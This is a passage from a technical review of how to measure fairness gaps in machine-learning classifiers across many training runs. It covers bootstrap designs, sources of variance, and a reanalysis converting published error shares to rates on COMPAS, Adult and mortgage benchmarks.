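| Models that predict negative | 70% | 40% |
| Noise term, cₙN | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | −0.2 × 0.1 = −0.02 |
| Bias, B | 0 | 1 |
| Variance term, cᵥV | +0.30 | −0.40 |
| Expected error | 0.34 | 0.58 |

Disagreement among the models raises person 1's expected error, because 30% of them depart from a majority prediction that is usually right, but it lowers person 2's, because the majority is usually wrong and 40% of the models depart from it. Replacing the single models with their majority vote would lower person 1's expected error from 34% to 10% and raise person 2's from 58% to 90%. Removing variance can therefore increase errors for some people, and it can widen the gap between groups if one group contains more people like person 2.

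Averaging the terms within each group and subtracting gives the mean signed gap:

m = (noise in a − noise in b) + (bias in a − bias in b) + (variance in a − variance in b)

The same split works for false positive and false negative rates, with the averages taken over people who have the relevant label.

Each source of a gap has a different remedy. More training data can reduce variance, especially if it comes from the group with fewer records. A more flexible model can reduce bias. If the recorded features predict outcomes less well in one group, that group has more noise, and only new features can close that part of the gap without making predictions worse for anyone.

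Chen and colleagues trained random forests on the Adult dataset with increasing amounts of data and averaged the results over 50 trials. The false negative gap between men and women fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 records to 10,000. They extrapolated the curves to unlimited data and estimated a false negative gap of about 4 points and a false positive gap of about 8. A large part of the false negative gap at 1,000 records therefore came from too little data. The drop may reflect a change in bias as well as variance, since the models' majority vote can also change as the training sets grow. Resampling can estimate the variance, but noise and bias are hard to estimate when the data include many features per person.

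### The nested bootstrap

Most researchers have one dataset and can't draw new ones from the population, so Chen and colleagues recommend bootstrapping to estimate the mean gap when the data are limited. Panero and colleagues use two layers of bootstrapping to vary both the training data and the people on whom they test:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample from the full dataset.
2. Split it into a training part and a validation part.
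3. Draw a second bootstrap sample from the training part and fit a model to it with the chosen fairness limit.
4. Measure that model's unfairness and accuracy on the validation part.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, keeping the same validation part.
6. Return to step 1 and repeat the whole process with a new outer sample.

In their simulations, Panero and colleagues drew 100 outer samples, each with 20 inner samples for linear regression or 50 for logistic regression. An evaluator could use the same scheme for a false positive gap by recording the signed gap in step 4. Results vary within an outer sample because the models differ, and the averages vary from one outer sample to another because the test subjects and available training records change.

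Drawing the bootstrap sample before splitting it causes a problem, because the sample repeats many records and copies of the same record can land in both the training and validation parts. With an 80/20 split, about 55% of the validation records would have a copy in the training part. This probably matters little for simple regressions, but a random forest can partly memorise its training data, so its error rates would look too low. Splitting the original records first and bootstrapping each part separately avoids the overlap.

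Panero and colleagues applied their bootstrap methods to COMPAS data on 5,855 defendants and to records of 20,800 law students. They varied the limit on the use of race, sex and age from 1% to 50%. Some combinations of race and sex in COMPAS had very few people, only two in the smallest, so the researchers resampled each combination separately. The models' actual unfairness varied more around the limit on COMPAS than on the law school data.

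They also computed confidence intervals for the weights that the models gave to race, sex and age. On the law school data, these intervals were narrow enough to distinguish models with neighbouring limits. On COMPAS, the intervals for limits of 20% and 50% overlapped, even though the 50% limit no longer constrained the model. A researcher who trained one COMPAS model at each limit would see clearly different weights and could easily attribute the difference to the stricter limit.

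Panero and colleagues conclude that anyone who must stay below a threshold with high probability should aim for a lower value, and that how much lower depends on the data. The bootstrap can estimate this margin, but only for the model type and tuning settings the researcher has already chosen.

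## Choosing what to vary between training runs

Like Panero and colleagues' bootstrap, a set of runs shows only the variation that the evaluator builds into it. Runs can differ in their preprocessing, train-test split, training sample, hyperparameters, initial weights, data order, and software or hardware. If an evaluator trains 100 neural networks that differ only in their initial weights, the spread of the 100 gaps shows how much the initial weights matter but leaves out every other source of variation.

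### Preprocessing

Before training, a researcher picks a version of the dataset, drops some records and decides how to code the rest, including who belongs to which group. Repeating an experiment with different but equally reasonable choices shows whether the result would hold if another researcher had made them. It doesn't estimate a probability, because nobody makes these choices at random.

In their review of data practices, Simson and colleagues looked at nine articles that used Bank Marketing, a dataset on whether a Portuguese bank's phone calls persuaded clients to open a term deposit. The articles used it in seven ways, which differed in the version of the data, the protected attribute (age, job or marital status) and how that attribute was turned into groups. The team trained 13 models under each of these seven scenarios and averaged the results over ten train-test splits. They ranked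 the models by F1 score, a measure of predictive performance, and by equalized odds difference, the larger of the absolute gaps between groups in true positive and false positive rates. The average correlation between scenarios was 0.747 for the F1 rankings but 0.04 for the fairness rankings, which were therefore practically unrelated. The second-fairest model under one scenario was the second least fair under another.

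Some of this contrast arises because the F1 score measures the same prediction task every time, while a gap between age groups is a different quantity from a gap between married and single people. Within a single split, the fairest and least fair models were only about 10 points apart on average, so the noise left after ten splits could reorder many of them. The result shows that "the fairest model on Bank Marketing" means little unless the researcher states the preprocessing, but it is weaker evidence that small changes in data cleaning alter the ranking.

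A multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, tries every combination of such choices. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied it to the public health insurance task in Folktables, comparing racial groups. They listed nine choices, such as whether to give the model a person's race, how to bin ages and incomes, and which cut-off score to use. The combinations produced 61,440 models, whose equalized odds differences covered the full possible range, 0 to 1. One of the choices was how to stratify the train-test split, which means keeping the proportions of labels, racial groups or both the same in the two parts. This choice explained 37.5% of the variance. The combination of stratification and cut-off explained another 31.3%, and the cut-off alone 8.1%. No other choice or combination explained as much as 1%.

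Two features of the set-up probably inflate these figures. The measure takes the largest difference between any two racial groups, and the smallest group made up about 0.01% of the data, so a few people could push it to 0 or 1. Each way of stratifying also puts different people in the test set, so the apparent effect of stratification may be partly due to chance differences between the test sets. The team found similar results with five random seeds, but this doesn't rule out the second problem, because the splits would differ from one another under any seed.

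Training a full multiverse of models takes a lot of compute, but a random 1% of the combinations, about 600 models, reproduced the importance of the main choices almost exactly. Some choices can be varied without training more models. Simson and colleagues also evaluated every model in 28 ways, for example by merging all minorities into one group or testing only on people in Los Angeles. For 94.5% of the models, the fairness measure varied by at least 0.9 across these evaluations. Someone who wanted a good score could pick the evaluation that gave the best one, so an evaluator should fix the groups and the test population before seeing any results.

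Preprocessing should also stay fixed in a comparison of methods. The benchmark *FFB* (2023) standardises both the preprocessing and the split, because earlier comparisons differed in both and got inconsistent results. But if the claim is about a dataset, the evaluator has to vary the preprocessing, since other people will prepare the same data differently.

### The train-test split and the training sample

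Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, tested a range of fairness methods on ten random splits of five datasets, using two thirds of the records for training. They reported "surprising variability in fairness measures" between splits. A new split changes both the training data and the test subjects, so this variability reflects both differences between the trained models and test-sampling error. Their smallest dataset, on a promotion exam for firefighters, had 118 records, which left about 39 people for testing. With so few people, test-sampling error alone can change a fairness gap substantially.

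An evaluator can produce many models from one dataset in three common ways.

| Method | Overlap between two training sets | Test subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | 75% of records | Different people for each model |
| Repeated 80/20 splits | 80% of records on average | Redrawn each time, with some overlap |
| Bootstrap of the training part | 63% of distinct records on average | The same people for every model |

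**Cross-validation** uses the data efficiently because each person is tested exactly once. But it gives only five or ten models, and no two of them are tested on the same people. Cooper and colleagues reject it because its error estimates can also vary a lot when the models do.

**Repeated splits** give as many models as the evaluator wants, but the training sets overlap so much that the models look more alike than they should. The size of this effect is easy to work out for a simple average. Suppose a dataset has n records, each run takes m of them without replacement, and σ² is the variance of a single record. Then:

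variance of the average between runs = (σ²/m) × (1 − m/n)

Across entirely new samples of m people, the variance of an average would be σ²/m. When the split is 80/20, the runs therefore show only 20% of the variance from drawing the training data, but 80% of the variance from drawing the test data. A trained model isn't an average, although the weights of a simple regression behave roughly like one in large samples. So repeated splits are a reasonable way to see test-sampling error, but a poor way to see how much a model would change if it were trained on data from new people.

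**The bootstrap** avoids this problem. The evaluator holds out a test set and resamples the training data with replacement. Cooper and colleagues trained 101 models this way on each of ten splits, or 1,010 per task. Within a split, all 101 models are tested on the same people, so the evaluator can compare their predictions person by person. Differences between splits also reflect the change in the people tested.

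The bootstrap may exaggerate how much models vary, because each sample leaves out many of the original records and a model trained on fewer people is usually less stable. The chance that n random draws all miss a particular record is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1/e, or 36.8%, as n grows. A bootstrap sample drawn from 4,000 COMPAS defendants therefore contains only about 2,530 distinct people, or 63% of them.

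How much the bootstrap overstates the variance depends on the model. It gives the right variance for a simple average, because a repeated record counts more than once. But a decision tree that keeps splitting until it fits every training record learns nothing from a second copy, so it behaves as if it had 2,530 records. If variance is inversely proportional to the number of records, the bootstrap overstates it by a factor of 1/0.632, or 1.58, and the standard deviation by about 26%. A random forest usually resamples again for each tree, so each tree trains on about 47% of the original records instead of the usual 63%. The average gap may also change, since Chen and colleagues found larger false negative gaps on Adult with smaller training sets.

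An error of 26% matters, but it wouldn't account for serious instability. If the gaps follow a normal distribution and a third of the bootstrap models reverse the average direction, correcting the standard deviation for the duplicates would still leave about 29% of them reversed.

With a large dataset, the evaluator can avoid both overlap and duplicates. The 576,978 Texas mortgage records would supply 100 separate training sets of 4,000, with more than 170,000 records left for testing. Bootstrapping one of those training sets and comparing the resulting spread with the spread across the separate sets would also show how much the bootstrap exaggerates the spread for that model and task.

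### Hyperparameters

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the depth of a decision tree or the size of a neural network's learning steps. Researchers often choose them by an automatic search, which has randomness of its own. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of this randomness on five deep-learning tasks. They ran 20 independent searches with each of three methods, with up to 200 trials per search. On average, the choice of hyperparameters changed performance about as much as the choice of initial weights.

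Careless tuning can also make a method look erratic. *FairPrep* (Schelter, He and colleagues, 2019) attributes much of the variability that earlier studies found in fairness methods to a failure to tune hyperparameters at all.

Repeating the hyperparameter search in every run shows how the whole procedure behaves, tuning included. An evaluator can hold the settings fixed if the claim concerns one stated configuration, or if an institution will keep the same settings whenever it retrains. Fixing them also saves compute, since a search with 200 trials makes each run take about 200 times as much. As a compromise, Bouthillier and colleagues suggest tuning once and then varying everything else at random. In their experiments, this came closer to the result of repeating the whole procedure than varying fewer sources did, and it used about a fiftieth of the compute that full repetition required.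 Varying more sources helps because runs that share a data split or a seed also share the chance error it introduces, and averaging those runs can't remove that error.

They also compared the other sources of variance by changing each one 200 times while keeping the rest fixed. Bootstrapping the data produced the most variance in performance. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as changing the data order. But they tested each bootstrap model on the records missing from its sample, so the test set changed every time. On the three classification tasks, the spread from bootstrapping was about what one would expect from the size of the test set alone, so the ranking doesn't show that new training data changes a model more than a new seed does. The ranking also covers only overall performance, and gaps between groups may behave differently.

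### Initial weights and data order

A neural network starts from random weights and adjusts them after each small batch of training examples. One pass through all the examples is an epoch, and the program usually shuffles them before each one. Ganesh and colleagues separated the effects of the starting weights and the shuffling on census data. They used the Folktables income task for California, with 195,665 people, and compared men and women. Their fairness measure was average odds, the mean of the absolute gaps in true positive and false positive rates. They trained a small network for 300 epochs, 50 times under each of three conditions:

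- Both the initial weights and the data order varied.
- Only the initial weights varied.
- Only the data order varied.

The fairness gaps ranged as widely when only the data order varied as when both the data order and the initial weights did. The range was much narrower when only the initial weights varied. The team also tracked each network's gap from epoch 100 to epoch 300 and measured how closely these changes matched between runs. The correlation averaged 0.94 for networks with different initial weights but the same data order, and was 0.04 for networks with the same initial weights but different data orders.

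The pattern held for the employment task and for a set of celebrity photographs. It weakened a little with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. With 30% dropout, the two correlations were 0.80 and 0.13.

Data order most affected predictions for women with high incomes, the smallest of the four groups defined by sex and income label. After epoch 100, when overall performance had settled, the share of people whose prediction changed at least once was almost twice as high in this group as in any other. These changes directly affect the gap in true positive rates between women and men.

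The most recent batches had the greatest influence. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 saved networks from different runs and trained them all further on the same sequence of batches. Within one epoch, their gaps converged on nearly the same value, regardless of their earlier training.

Someone can therefore steer the gap without adding, removing or relabelling any records. The team rearranged the training data so that the final batches contained high-income and low-income women in a chosen ratio, and moved the surplus records to the beginning. One epoch with equal numbers reduced the gap about as well as established mitigation methods. One epoch with three low-income women for every high-income woman made the gap worse than in ordinary training, while overall performance changed little. Mitigation methods didn't fully protect against this. A training penalty for unequal error rates limited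 the damage from the harmful order, but the gap still grew. An auditor who inspects only the training data would miss this kind of manipulation.

The experiment kept one train-test split throughout, so it doesn't show whether data order matters more than which people are in the training data. Its findings on data order also don't apply to random forests and other models that don't learn in shuffled batches, though these make random choices of their own. For any model with random training, repeating the training with different seeds shows how much the gap depends on chance once the data and settings are fixed. An evaluator should hold the seeds fixed only to isolate another source of variation, as Cooper and colleagues did to study the training data.

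### Software and hardware

The same code and data can produce different models on different machines. Zhang and Chu cite earlier work in which training on another type of chip changed the disparities between groups. Researchers can also overlook random choices in their software. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes identical runs that gave different results because a fairness tool had its own random seed, which nobody had set.

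Repeating an experiment on a second machine shows whether others can expect the same result. For most other purposes, an evaluator can use one machine and report the software versions.

### When changing the seed does nothing

Changing the seed barely affects some models. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied a system that predicts which students at an Ontario college will complete their programme. They tested six ways of adjusting its predictions to make them fairer. One trains an additional logistic regression with a random element, so the team repeated it with 20 seeds. The error rates by sex and by residency status were the same in every run, and for residency the method changed exactly 706 predictions each time. Among the age groups, only the 778 students of unknown age showed any change, and their false positive rate varied by half a percentage point.

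This stability follows from the method. Logistic regression normally has a single best solution for a given set of records, and the seed affects only the path the program takes to reach it. A neural network has many possible end points, so a different path can lead to a different model. The method also selected which group to help by counting the students in each group, and the seed does not affect those counts. The team trained the main model, a set of decision trees that predicted the students' success, only once and did not retrain it for the seed test.

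Training on different records would still change the model, because the best solution depends on the data. In Panero and colleagues' bootstrap experiments on COMPAS, even regression models varied in how unfair they were. Results also depend on who is in the test set. In the Ontario study, the smallest group was 42 test students whose gender was unknown. Their true positive rate was 66.7% under all 20 seeds, but only 18 of them were successful students, and the system identified 12 of those. When McConvey and colleagues resampled the test records without changing the method, the 95% interval for this rate ran from 44% to 88%. A paper that reported only the results from the 20 seeds would make the rate look exact.

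### Matching the runs to the claim

An evaluator should vary whatever could differ for the people who will rely on the fairness claim. A bank that retrains its model each year will have new customers in its data and probably a new random seed, but will prepare the records with the same code. Someone who reads a paper about COMPAS and trains their own classifier may change all three.

| Claim | Vary | Hold fixed |
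|---|---|---|
| This deployed model has a gap | Test subjects | The model, its cut-off and the software that runs it |
| This learning process tends to produce a gap | Training sample, seeds and test subjects, plus hyperparameters if users will tune again | Preprocessing and model type |
| Classifiers trained on this dataset disfavour a group | All of the above, plus preprocessing and model type | The definitions of the groups and the label |
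| This mitigation method shrinks the gap | Splits, training samples and seeds | Everything except the method within each pair of runs |

The last row also resolves an apparent conflict between Bouthillier and colleagues, who want to vary as much as possible, and *FFB*, which calls for standard splits. A comparison is unfair if one method gets an easier split than another. Friedler and colleagues avoided this by running every method on the same ten splits.

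When the number of runs is limited, changing all the relevant sources of variation at once is usually best. For example, an evaluator with 100 runs available could make ten splits, draw ten bootstrap samples from each, and use a new seed for every run. This gives the total spread but doesn't show how much each source contributes. Measuring each contribution requires separate batches of runs that change one source at a time, and the variances from these batches won't add up to the total because the sources interact.

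Preprocessing choices need separate treatment because they have no natural probabilities with which to weight an average. If a gap is 8 points when a researcher keeps all racial groups and 2 points when they merge the minority groups, the average of 5 describes neither analysis. The evaluator should report both results, each with its own spread over training samples and seeds.

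## What thousands of models showed on the standard benchmarks

Cooper and colleagues (posted 2023, published 2024) varied only the training sample. They trained enough models on each benchmark to estimate the average gap and the spread around it, and concluded that most fairness benchmarks are close to fair before anyone applies a mitigation method. But their tables report gaps in error shares. After conversion to error rates, some benchmarks still look close to fair, but COMPAS and Adult don't.

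### The design of the study

For each task and model type, the team followed the same steps:

1. Hold out 20% to 30% of the records at random as a test set.
2. Draw 101 bootstrap samples from the remaining records and train one model on each.
3. Test all 101 models on the same held-out people.
4. Repeat with a new split, for ten splits in total.

This produced 1,010 models each time. On the large census and mortgage datasets, the team used five splits, which gave 505 models. They chose the hyperparameters once in advance and set the cut-off at 0.5 throughout.

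The tasks cover 16 comparisons between groups:

- COMPAS, by race
- Adult, South German Credit and Taiwan Credit (30,000 credit-card customers, some of whom defaulted), by sex
- the Folktables income, employment and public health insurance tasks for California, each by sex and by race
- the 2017 mortgage records for New York and Texas, each by sex, race and ethnicity

For every comparison, the team trained logistic regressions, decision trees (which sort people by a series of yes-or-no questions) and random forests (which combine many such trees). They also tried support vector machines and small neural networks on some tasks. On COMPAS, each model type took less than an hour to run on their cluster, including the ensembles they built afterwards.

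Two much larger experiments tested whether the averages were stable. One used 100 splits of COMPAS and trained 1,001 logistic regressions on each, for a total of 100,100 models. The other used 1,000 splits of South German Credit and trained just over a million random forests.

### The averages and the authors' conclusion

The 100,100 logistic regressions trained on COMPAS had these average results:

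| | Overall error | False positive share | False negative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white defendants | 33.3% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White defendants | 33.2% | 12.5% | 20.7% |

The gaps are only 2.3 and 2.2 points, in opposite directions. In the smaller experiments on COMPAS, random forests had average gaps of 2.0 points for false positives and 0.9 for false negatives, and decision trees had gaps of 0.2 and 0.3.

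Cooper and colleagues had set out to study arbitrary predictions. At first they thought these results must be wrong, because other researchers routinely report much larger gaps on COMPAS and German Credit, two of the field's three standard benchmarks. But the individual models had large gaps in both directions. The team concluded that these gaps cancel out, so the average of many unfair models "is essentially fair". They think other researchers see more unfairness because they study a handful of single models. The team also tried to reproduce many well-cited experiments but almost always failed, usually because the code was unavailable.

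They name Adult by sex and census employment by sex as the two main exceptions, with gaps above 3 points. On Adult, random forests had an average false negative share of 5.3% for women and 11.6% for men. On the employment task, logistic regressions had an average false positive share of 20.1% for women and 12.0% for men. A few other gaps in their tables also exceed 3 points. For example, logistic regressions on the income task had gaps of 4.0 and 4.9 points between men and women.

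Their broadest claim covers ensembles that decline to predict when their members disagree too much. But they also make the claim about the plain averages on COMPAS and South German Credit, with no intervention.

### Converting the shares to rates

The conversion to rates needs only each group's base rate, b:

false positive rate = false positive share / (1 − b)

false negative rate = false negative share / b

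The paper doesn't list the base rates, but its tables contain enough information to recover them. They give the fraction of each group that the models predicted positive, which consists of true positives and false positives. The people with a positive label consist of true positives and false negatives. Therefore:

b = fraction predicted positive − false positive share + false negative share

For non-white defendants in the logistic regression table, this is 45.3 − 14.7 + 18.3 = 48.9%. The decision tree and random forest tables both give 49.0%. For white defendants, the three tables give 38.9%, 38.8% and 38.9%.

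This agreement also confirms that the columns hold shares. If they held conditional rates, the tables would imply that 27%, 31% or 30% of white defendants reoffended, depending on the model type. The true figure can't depend on the model, and ProPublica's count was 39%.

With base rates of 49% and 39%, the results for the 100,100 models become:

| | Non-white | White | Gap in rates | Gap in shares |
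|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 14.8 / 0.51 = 29.0% | 12.5 / 0.61 = 20.5% | +8.5 | +2.3 |
| False negatives | 18.5 / 0.49 = 37.8% | 20.7 / 0.39 = 53.1% | −15.3 | −2.2 |

On average, the models wrongly flagged 29% of non-white defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 20.5% of white defendants. They missed 38% of non-white defendants who did reoffend, compared with 53% of white defendants. The differences between the groups' rates are mean signed gaps, so gaps in opposite directions have cancelled out.

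Training 100,100 models doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 6,167 defendants. We can roughly estimate that uncertainty by treating the whole dataset as one test set. The tables imply that about two thirds of the defendants were non-white, which gives 95% margins of about 3 points for the false positive gap and 4 points for the false negative gap. Both gaps are well outside these margins.

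The shares hide the gaps because the two groups have different base rates. On COMPAS, the false positive shares are equal only when the non-white false positive rate is about 1.2 times the white rate (0.61 / 0.51). Similar cancellation is likely on other benchmarks because classifiers tend to predict positive more often for the group with the higher base rate, which raises that group's false positive rate. But a smaller proportion of that group is actually negative, which lowers its false positive share.

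An error share is still meaningful, since it is the chance that a random member of the group experiences that kind of error. But shares can't show whether a model satisfies equalized odds or contradicts ProPublica's best-known comparison, because both concern rates.

Cooper and colleagues cite ProPublica as an example of the larger gaps in the literature. The contrast with their own results comes partly from comparing shares with rates. ProPublica found that the commercial tool's false-positive rates differed by 21 points between groups, compared with 8.5 for the average logistic regression. For false-negative rates, the gaps were 20 and 15.3 points. The average model seems less unequal than the tool, especially for false positives, but it is far from parity. The comparison is loose because ProPublica compared black and white defendants and used a different cut-off.

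On Adult, the conversion reverses the direction of the false negative gap. The tables imply that 11.4% of women and 31.7% of men had high incomes. For random forests, the calculation is:

women: 5.3 / 0.114 = 46%

men: 11.6 / 0.317 = 37%

The forests misclassified high-income women as low-income more often than they did high-income men, with a gap of about 10 points in false negative rates. In the published shares, false negatives were instead 6.3 points higher for men. The forests also misclassified low-income men as high-income more often than they did low-income women. This false positive gap was 6 points in the published shares and 10 points in rates.

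### Which benchmarks are close to fair

The same calculation works for 15 of the 16 comparisons. Each cell in the table below gives the larger of the absolute false positive and false negative gaps, first in shares and then in rates. The larger gap in rates is the equalized odds difference between the group averages. Rounding in the published figures can shift a converted gap by about a point.

| Comparison | Logistic regression | Decision trees | Random forests |
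|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 2.4 → 15.9 | 0.3 → 9.8 | 2.0 → 12.4 |
| Adult, sex | 6.7 → 9.6 | 6.2 → 11.0 | 6.3 → 10.0 |
| Taiwan Credit, sex | 2.4 → 1.0 | 1.7 → 1.6 | 1.7 → 1.7 |
| Census income, sex | 4.9 → 4.1 | 2.9 → 1.9 | 2.8 → 1.2 |
| Census income, race | 0.6 → 6.3 | 1.4 → 3.1 | 0.7 → 4.2 |
| Census employment, sex | 8.1 → 11.2 | 6.1 → 8.1 | 6.0 → 8.1 |
| Census employment, race | 1.0 → 2.0 | 0.6 → 1.1 | 0.8 → 1.5 |
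| Public insurance, sex | 0.9 → 4.2 | 0.6 → 2.9 | 0.7 → 2.8 |
| Public insurance, race | 3.0 → 2.5 | 1.8 → 1.9 | 2.2 → 2.1 |
| New York mortgages, ethnicity | 2.2 → 14.4 | 1.6 → 4.6 | 0.7 → 7.2 |
| New York mortgages, race | 3.0 → 15.7 | 2.5 → 3.9 | 1.8 → 5.8 |
| New York mortgages, sex | 0.3 → 2.1 | 0.3 → 1.7 | 0.4 → 2.4 |
| Texas mortgages, ethnicity | 4.0 → 11.2 | 2.4 → 3.0 | 1.7 → 4.1 |
| Texas mortgages, race | 1.2 → 0.9 | 1.2 → 2.3 | 0.8 → 3.5 |
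| Texas mortgages, sex | 1.4 → 6.2 | 0.8 → 2.8 | 0.7 → 4.1 |

(The COMPAS row comes from the experiments with ten splits, so its logistic regression figure differs slightly from the one for 100,100 models.)

The conversion can also shrink the gap, as it does between men and women on the income task for all three model types. In four comparisons, the gap stays below 3 points whichever model is used: Taiwan Credit by sex, employment by race, public insurance by race, and New York mortgages by sex. For these, the original description of the averages as close to fair is still accurate.

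On other tasks, groups with almost identical shares have different rates. Logistic regressions on the income task had a false negative share of 11.6% for both white and non-white people, but they missed 26% of white people with high incomes and 32% of non-white people with high incomes. On the New York mortgages, the false positive shares by race differed by only 0.2 points. But of the applications that lenders had turned down, the models would have approved 54% of those from white applicants and 38% of those from non-white applicants.

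The mortgage results also contain a labelling error. The paper's main text gives false negative figures of 10.1% and 9.4% for random forests on New York mortgages by ethnicity, but the detailed tables list these numbers as false positives. The false negative shares in those tables are 9.0% and 8.6%.

Whether "most" benchmarks are close to fair depends on the tolerance. At a limit of 3 points, the paper's cutoff for exceptions, 8 of the 45 results exceed it in shares and 25 in rates. At 5 points, the counts fall to 6 and 16, so most results are within the limit on both measures. Logistic regression has the largest gaps and exceeds 5 points in 8 of its 15 comparisons. Rounding could move a few results across either limit. Many of the 45 results also use the same people, so the counts are weak evidence about fairness benchmarks in general. The verdict on COMPAS and Adult, two of the three most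 used benchmarks, is the same at either limit.

The table omits South German Credit. The recovered base rate for women is 73% in one of the source tables and about 80% in the other two, because each test set contained so few women. In the experiment with a million forests, the average false positive share was 18.3% for women and 17.1% for men. If the base rate was 73% in both groups, the false positive rates would be about 68% for women and 63% for men. But the women's share had a standard deviation of 7.2 points across splits, or about 27 points in the rate. Cooper and colleagues write that the dataset has too few people to generalise reliably. The dataset therefore can't support a claim of parity or of unfairness.

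### Why unstable models can have smaller gaps

In 12 of the 15 comparisons, the decision trees had a smaller gap in rates than the logistic regressions. They were also the least accurate models on COMPAS, with errors of about 38% to 39%, compared with 33% for logistic regression. Random errors can make a model's group rates more similar. Suppose someone replaces a fraction r of a model's predictions, chosen at random, with coin tosses. Each group's false positive rate then becomes

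new rate = (1 − r) × old rate + r × 0.5

The second term is the same for both groups, so it drops out of the difference:

new gap = (1 − r) × old gap

If a fifth of the predictions are coin tosses, a 15-point gap shrinks to 12 points, even though the underlying decisions are no fairer.

Variance between models can hide a disparity as well as create one. In *On Fairness and Stability* (2023), decision trees on COMPAS and a neural network on the Folktables employment task became less stable but gained parity between groups in their systematic errors. For another kind of tree-based model on COMPAS, which had low accuracy, attempts to make the predictions more stable removed this benefit and made the model less fair.

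Random errors probably don't explain all of the differences between model types. On the Texas mortgages, random forests were about as accurate as logistic regressions, but their gap by ethnicity was 4 points, compared with 11 for the logistic regressions. So an average over thousands of runs of one model type describes only that type.

### Other estimates from many runs

The converted figures come from arithmetic on published tables, so they are accurate only if the tables are. Studies that calculated conditional rates directly provide a separate check.

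Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, used the same size of COMPAS dataset, a larger version of Adult, the original German Credit data, Bank Marketing, and a dataset on healthcare needs. They compared groups by sex, race or age in eight ways and trained four types of model for each, which gave 32 tasks. For every task they made 20 random splits, with 70% of the records for training, and averaged the results. Their main aim was to test mitigation methods, but they also reported how the models behaved without any:

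| Average over 32 tasks | Privileged group | Unprivileged group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions | 48.9% | 34.8% | 14.1 |
| True positive rate | 70.4% | 60.5% | 9.9 |
| False positive rate | 33.4% | 22.9% | 10.5 |

A positive prediction is favourable in every task. On COMPAS, for instance, it means the model predicts no new offence. People in the privileged groups were therefore more likely to get a favourable prediction whether or not their recorded label was favourable.

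Chen, Li and colleagues averaged each group's rates before comparing them, so their gaps don't have the upward bias that comes from averaging absolute values. These gaps are close to the converted gaps for Adult and much larger than the gaps in shares that Cooper and colleagues reported for most benchmarks.

However, an average over 32 tasks doesn't show how many are close to parity. If 17 tasks had true positive gaps of 3 points, the other 15 would need an average gap of about 18 points for the overall average to be 9.9. That is possible, given the converted results for COMPAS. These results are good evidence that the average gap on common benchmarks is far from zero, but they aren't enough to determine whether "most" of the benchmarks are close to fair.

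There is more direct evidence for Adult. The single random forest that Chen, Johansson and Sontag tested missed high-income women more often than high-income men, although the 6-point gap could have been due to chance. Rudoler and colleagues' estimate of 12.2 points for yes-or-no predictions is in the same direction, and its interval excludes zero. Both results match the direction of the gap after conversion and contradict the direction suggested by the shares.

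On COMPAS, Kamp and colleagues reported an average gap of 21.7 points between black and white defendants, which also points to a large disparity, though it comes from one fixed model. The gap between white and all non-white defendants would probably be smaller, because the non-white group also includes groups with lower base rates.

This evidence contradicts the claim that average models are close to fair on COMPAS and Adult. The average gaps are roughly 6 to 16 points on COMPAS and 8 to 11 on Adult, depending on the type of model and error. The main evidence for the census and mortgage tasks is the converted tables, which suggest a clear gap in employment by sex and gaps on the New York mortgages by race and ethnicity. The size of the mortgage gaps appears to depend heavily on the model.

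### The spread between single models

Even when the average gap is large, the gaps of individual models can vary widely. Cooper and colleagues published the most extreme of their 1,010 COMPAS random forests. The table below shows four of these, with approximate rates calculated from the average base rates. A positive gap means that the model made more errors of that kind for non-white defendants.

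| Random forest | Non-white share | White share | Gap in shares | Gap in rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive false positive gap | 20.1% | 10.1% | +10.0 | about +23 |
| Largest negative false positive gap | 17.4% | 21.2% | −3.8 | about −1 |
| Largest positive false negative gap | 22.9% | 18.4% | +4.5 | about 0 |
| Third-largest negative false negative gap | 17.3% | 23.8% | −6.5 | about −26 |

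Someone who trained only one forest could therefore have reported a false positive gap of 23 points or almost none, even though the same learning process produced all of these forests. The three with the largest gaps against non-white defendants had overall errors between 35.8% and 37.7%, so it would have been hard to tell from their overall accuracy that their gaps were unusual.

Converting shares to rates weakens the evidence that retraining reverses the direction of these gaps. The group with the larger false positive share clearly differs between forests, but the forest with the largest gap against white defendants has nearly equal false positive rates for the two groups. No forest had a share gap below −3.8 points. At the average base rates, a forest with a non-white false positive share of at least 14% could therefore have had a rate gap of at most about 2 points against white defendants.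 Base rates vary a little between test sets, so a few small reversals are possible.

Reversals do occur in overall error, where the distinction between shares and rates doesn't apply. One forest misclassified 40.5% of non-white defendants and 31.5% of white defendants, a gap of +9.0 points. Another misclassified 35.2% of non-white defendants and 42.2% of white defendants, a gap of −7.0 points.

The larger experiment with logistic regression had a similar pattern. Its 100,100 models had gaps in both directions, large gaps were rarer than small ones, and false positives were higher for non-white defendants more often than for white defendants. The 100 models with the lowest overall error were closer to parity on average. All of these comparisons used shares, so they can't show how many models reversed the gap in rates.

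It is also unclear how much of the spread reflects real differences between models. A typical COMPAS test set in this study had about 1,000 non-white and 500 white defendants. At the forests' error rates, the random choice of test defendants alone gives the gap in overall error a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. If a single forest with the average gap of 1 point were tested on 1,000 independent samples of this size, its measured gap would range from about −7 to +9 points, which is almost exactly the range that the 1,010 forests covered.

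The forests were tested on only ten test sets, though, each shared by 101 forests, rather than on 1,000 independent ones. If the forests sharing a test set had all made the same predictions, there would have been only ten different results and a narrower range, so they must have disagreed about many individuals. But models can disagree about individuals and still have the same error rates in the whole population, so the wide range doesn't prove that the forests' population gaps differed.

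The published extremes also suggest that the split mattered. The three forests with the largest false positive gaps against non-white defendants all came from the eighth split, and the three with the largest gaps in overall error against white defendants all came from the fifth. Forests from the same split share a test set and a pool of training records. Either could have caused this pattern, which is hard to explain by the bootstrap samples alone.

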